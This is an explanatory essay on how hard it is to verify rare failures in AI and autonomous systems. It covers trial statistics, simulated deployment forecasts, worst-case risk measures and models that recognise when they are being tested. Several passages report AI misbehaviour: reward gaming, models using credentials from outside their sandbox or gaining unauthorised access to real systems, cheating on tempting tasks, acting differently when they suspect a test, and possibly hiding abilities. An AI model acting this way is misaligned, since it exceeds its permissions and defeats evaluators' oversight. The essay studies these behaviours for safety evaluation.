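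Predicting a system's behavior is hardest for someone who has to approve it before it acts. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that an agent building its own successor must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe or do. Human evaluators are in the same position, so they have to rely on more general facts, such as how often the system has failed and under what conditions.

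### How little a winning record shows

Heron's program beat its human opponent 5–0. A program that wins each fight with probability p wins five in a row with probability p⁵, which is 5% when p is 0.55. Five straight wins therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the program wins more than 55% of its fights against that opponent. At the same confidence level, five flights without a crash show only that the crash rate is below 45%.

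Longer records improve the estimate of the failure rate slowly. If the rate is r, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials if none fail and about 474,000 if one does. If their checks catch only half of all failures, evaluators need 600,000 trials with no detected failures.

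The trials also have to resemble the situations the system will face. Suppose a program fails in one ordinary game in a million, but in 90% of games against an opponent who knows its weakness. If one opponent in 10,000 knows it, the program fails in about nine of every 100,000 games, almost always against those opponents. An evaluator who ran 300,000 ordinary games would have a 74% chance of seeing no failures.

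Even an exact win rate doesn't measure danger, because it counts all losses equally. For example, a drone that finishes a race one second late and a drone that flies into the crowd both count as one loss.

### When simulation can supply the trials

For anything dangerous or expensive, usually only a simulator can run 300,000 trials. Its results are useful if it reproduces the causes of failure as well as normal operation. If a loose cable causes one real crash in 10,000 and the simulator doesn't model cables, a million simulated runs without a crash won't reveal that risk. TU Delft's simulator had a similar gap, so it predicted the racing drone's speeds well but not its crashes.

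OpenAI has measured how well simulation predicts the behaviour of chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the beginnings of real conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies and compared the rates with those in actual use. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

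The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools the model could use. A more realistic simulation would have reduced these errors more than extra trials. If the simulation had matched the real environment exactly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

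Across all 20 categories, simulation was no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. But it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, which are the ones evaluators most need to know about.

Williams and colleagues estimate that the lowest rate at which they could detect a new kind of misbehaviour is about 0.003%. Observing no misbehaviour in 100,000 trials would give the same upper limit on its rate. At that rate, it would still occur about 30,000 times in a billion replies.

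Developers can also search old records for rare failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

An early scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful failure rate, because models in most of those runs presumably had no internet access and so could not have failed this way.

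### Average results and the worst 5%

Two policies (rules for choosing actions) can have the same average result but very different worst cases. Suppose one delivery robot costs $100 on half its trips and $300 on the other half. Another costs $100 on 99% of its trips and $10,100 on the remaining 1%, when it crashes. Both average $200 a trip.

Conditional value at risk measures the average result in a chosen share of the worst cases. For the worst 5% of trips, it is $300 for the first robot. For the robot that crashes, the worst 5% consists of the 1% of trips with a crash and another 4% that cost $100 each, so the figure is

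(1 × $10,100 + 4 × $100)/5 = $2,100

A simpler measure, value at risk, is the cost that a policy stays within on 95% of trips. It is $300 for the first robot and $100 for the second, which sometimes crashes, so the more dangerous robot looks safer. A short test can mislead in the same way. The second robot has a 61% chance of completing 50 trips without a crash, in which case it would seem to cost half as much as the first.

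A designer can also train a system to improve its results in the worst 5% of runs instead of its average result. Training is then slow because only one run in 20 falls in that group. Even then, a disaster that happens once in 100,000 runs makes up only one five-thousandth of the worst 5%, so it hardly changes that group's average unless the harm is enormous.

### Making a system more careful

Designers can make a system more careful by penalising bad outcomes in training, but it is hard to know how large the penalty should be. The rough and exact drivers passing a wall both had a crash penalty of 100, yet the rough driver crashed far more often.

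In constrained reinforcement learning, designers set the acceptable failure rate. The program learns to collect as much reward as it can while keeping a measure of failure, such as average crashes per pass, below a limit. A common method adjusts the penalty for failures during training, raising it when the program exceeds the limit and lowering it when the program is below the limit.

If the limit is one crash in 10,000 passes, each driver has to aim 3.72 standard deviations from the wall. The rough driver moves its aim from 1.48 m to 1.86 m from the wall, which corresponds to a crash penalty of about 1,260. To meet the same limit, the exact driver moves only 3 mm farther out, which corresponds to a penalty of about 126.

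The limit applies only on average, so a program that crashes on 1% of wet passes and never on dry ones would meet it if one pass in 100 were wet. Hard limits, such as a minimum altitude, apply to every action, but they depend on accurate sensors and correct predictions of how the machine will respond.

Caution has reduced measured performance by varying amounts. Watson's risk controls lowered its win probability by only 0.3 percentage points. TU Delft's safer M23 network finished more of its flights than M17 did, but its best time was about a third slower. Simply raising GT Sophy's collision penalty made it drive very timidly on the fastest track.

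### Keeping a system close to human play

Another method keeps a program's choices close to those of people. The researchers who introduced it for Diplomacy call it piKL. The program maximises

value − λ · D, where D = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/h(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the program chooses action a, and h(a) is the probability a model of human play assigns to it. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The best policy chooses each action with probability proportional to h(a) · e^(v(a)/λ), where v(a) is the action's value. As λ decreases, the program shifts from staying close to human play toward choosing the action with the highest value.

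Suppose people choose a standard move 90% of the time, a blunder 10% of the time and an unfamiliar move once in 10,000 games. The standard move wins 50% of games, the blunder 30% and the unfamiliar move 55%.

| λ | Standard move | Blunder | Unfamiliar move | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human play only | 90% | 10% | 0.01% | 48.0% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 98.4% | Almost 0% | 1.6% | 50.1% |
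| 0.005 | 29% | Almost 0% | 71% | 53.5% |

At a λ of 0.05, the program plays better than people and is easier to predict, because it has nearly stopped blundering. It can improve much further only by using the unfamiliar move. It switches to that move suddenly, between a λ of 0.01 and 0.005, so a designer who adjusts λ slightly may get a very different program.

Results from Diplomacy show that a program can become stronger without becoming less human-like. The first piKL program for the game predicted human moves as well as a program that only imitated people, and played much better. Two versions of Diplodocus, which used a later form of the method, ranked first and third in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. But Diplodocus used the early fleet opening that an expert found too uncomfortable to copy, so a program that stays close to human play overall can still use unfamiliar strategies.

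Familiar play is easier for experts to supervise because they object to fewer good moves. If one move in 1,000 is a blunder, an expert who catches 90% of blunders but also objects to 5% of good moves will be right in about 2% of their objections. That share rises to about 15% if the expert objects to only 0.5% of good moves.

Familiar behaviour also helps other people react safely. A person could run into a machine that braked unexpectedly early, just as GT Sophy could run into a person who did.

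However, a program that stays close to human play may repeat some human mistakes. Unfamiliar play can also be the more careful choice, as with TD-Gammon's opening play and GT Sophy's early braking. Learning from people also doesn't guarantee behaviour that people would expect. Language models learn from human writing, yet none of the three in Payne's simulated nuclear crises ever chose a concession.

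The case for familiar play is strongest when a person has time to step in. The racing drone Swift reacts too fast for a supervisor to judge a single manoeuvre before it happens, so limits on speed and position would be more useful. For a system that advises on decisions that take hours or days, it may be worth giving up some strength to get advice that people can check.

### What to vary in a test

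A system that behaves well on average may behave badly in particular situations. Evaluators should therefore vary the conditions one at a time and look for sudden changes in its choices.

| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Stakes | A program weighs gains and losses as its training taught it to. A fighter program that attacks at a 51% chance of a kill will do so whether or not a pilot is on board, unless its designers change its reward or inputs. |
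| Score | A gamble that makes sense for a player who is behind can throw away a lead. Some systems, such as Swift, ignore the score. |
| Deadline | A system that seems restrained when it has plenty of time may take extreme risks when time is short. |
| Opponent | Ordinary opponents may never create the position in which a system fails. |
| Sensor error | A precise system may leave too little room for bad data. |

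Tests need to use closely spaced scores near a breakpoint, because a precise player can switch from a safe option to a gamble when the score changes by a single point. Testing only at deficits of 4 and 8 points would show that the behaviour changed, but not the deficit at which it changed.

Some failures may occur only when two conditions are combined. A program might handle either being behind or having a deadline, but gamble wildly when it faces both. Five conditions with three settings each give 243 combinations, so testing each one 300,000 times would take about 73 million trials. Evaluators could instead run a few trials of every combination, then concentrate on those where the program's choices change most or a failure would do the most harm.

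### Official testing rules

The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, including tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. A weapon has to complete its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more instructions from an operator. After changes to the system, testers must check that its critical safety features still work.

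The directive requires senior officials to review new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exemptions for some types. It also requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but it sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials.

Official guidance for large passenger aircraft in the United States and Europe allows a catastrophic failure condition only if it is expected to occur about once in a billion flight hours or less often. To show this through flight testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight in one aircraft. Manufacturers therefore rely mostly on analysis of the design and data about its parts. Such analysis is much harder for a neural network, because nobody can read its rules and check them one by one.

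### When a system suspects a test

A Go program's only input is the position, which looks the same in a test and in a championship. But a language model can often distinguish a test from real use, and may act differently when it does.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers scored higher than its predecessors. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it.

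Anthropic did not publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 for this reason. In an explanation quoted by Willison (2025), it said that the model had often said that it recognised the scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to be representative of real extreme situations.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 after testing it in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment), according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out of the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

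Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. They said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. The drop from 39% to 3.1% may reflect a safer model, better recognition of tests, or both.

The size of the effect that test awareness has on a model's behaviour is disputed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema points out that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored high for test awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. A high score means that a reading of the model's internal activity linked its awareness to something it chose to do. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour,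 or in which direction.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a writer posting as peralice describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

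Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use, but that this had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects". *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a compliance gap of more than 1%. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that the ability to detect a test does not always coincide with a change in behaviour.

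Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six OpenAI models all did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of the tests and 4.6–23.5% of the real cases.

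The purpose the models thought the test had mattered more. The test checked whether they respected warnings, and models that recognized this succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they mistook a genuine warning for a trick. In a separate experiment, telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions.

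Test awareness can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is, so evaluators cannot correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 70% of tests and 10% of real cases, it misbehaves 3.7% of the time in testing and 9.1% in use. If the 1% and 10% rates are swapped, the test exaggerates the danger, with misbehaviour at 7.3% in testing and 1.9% in use. A model may also underperform on purpose. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic warns that a model could hide dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

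Models are less likely to detect tests built from real conversations. Williams and colleagues found that models identified their simulations as tests about as rarely as they mistook real use for a test. But as Infobae reports, a model may still detect a test when a simulated tool gives inconsistent answers, and newer models may detect tests that earlier ones missed.
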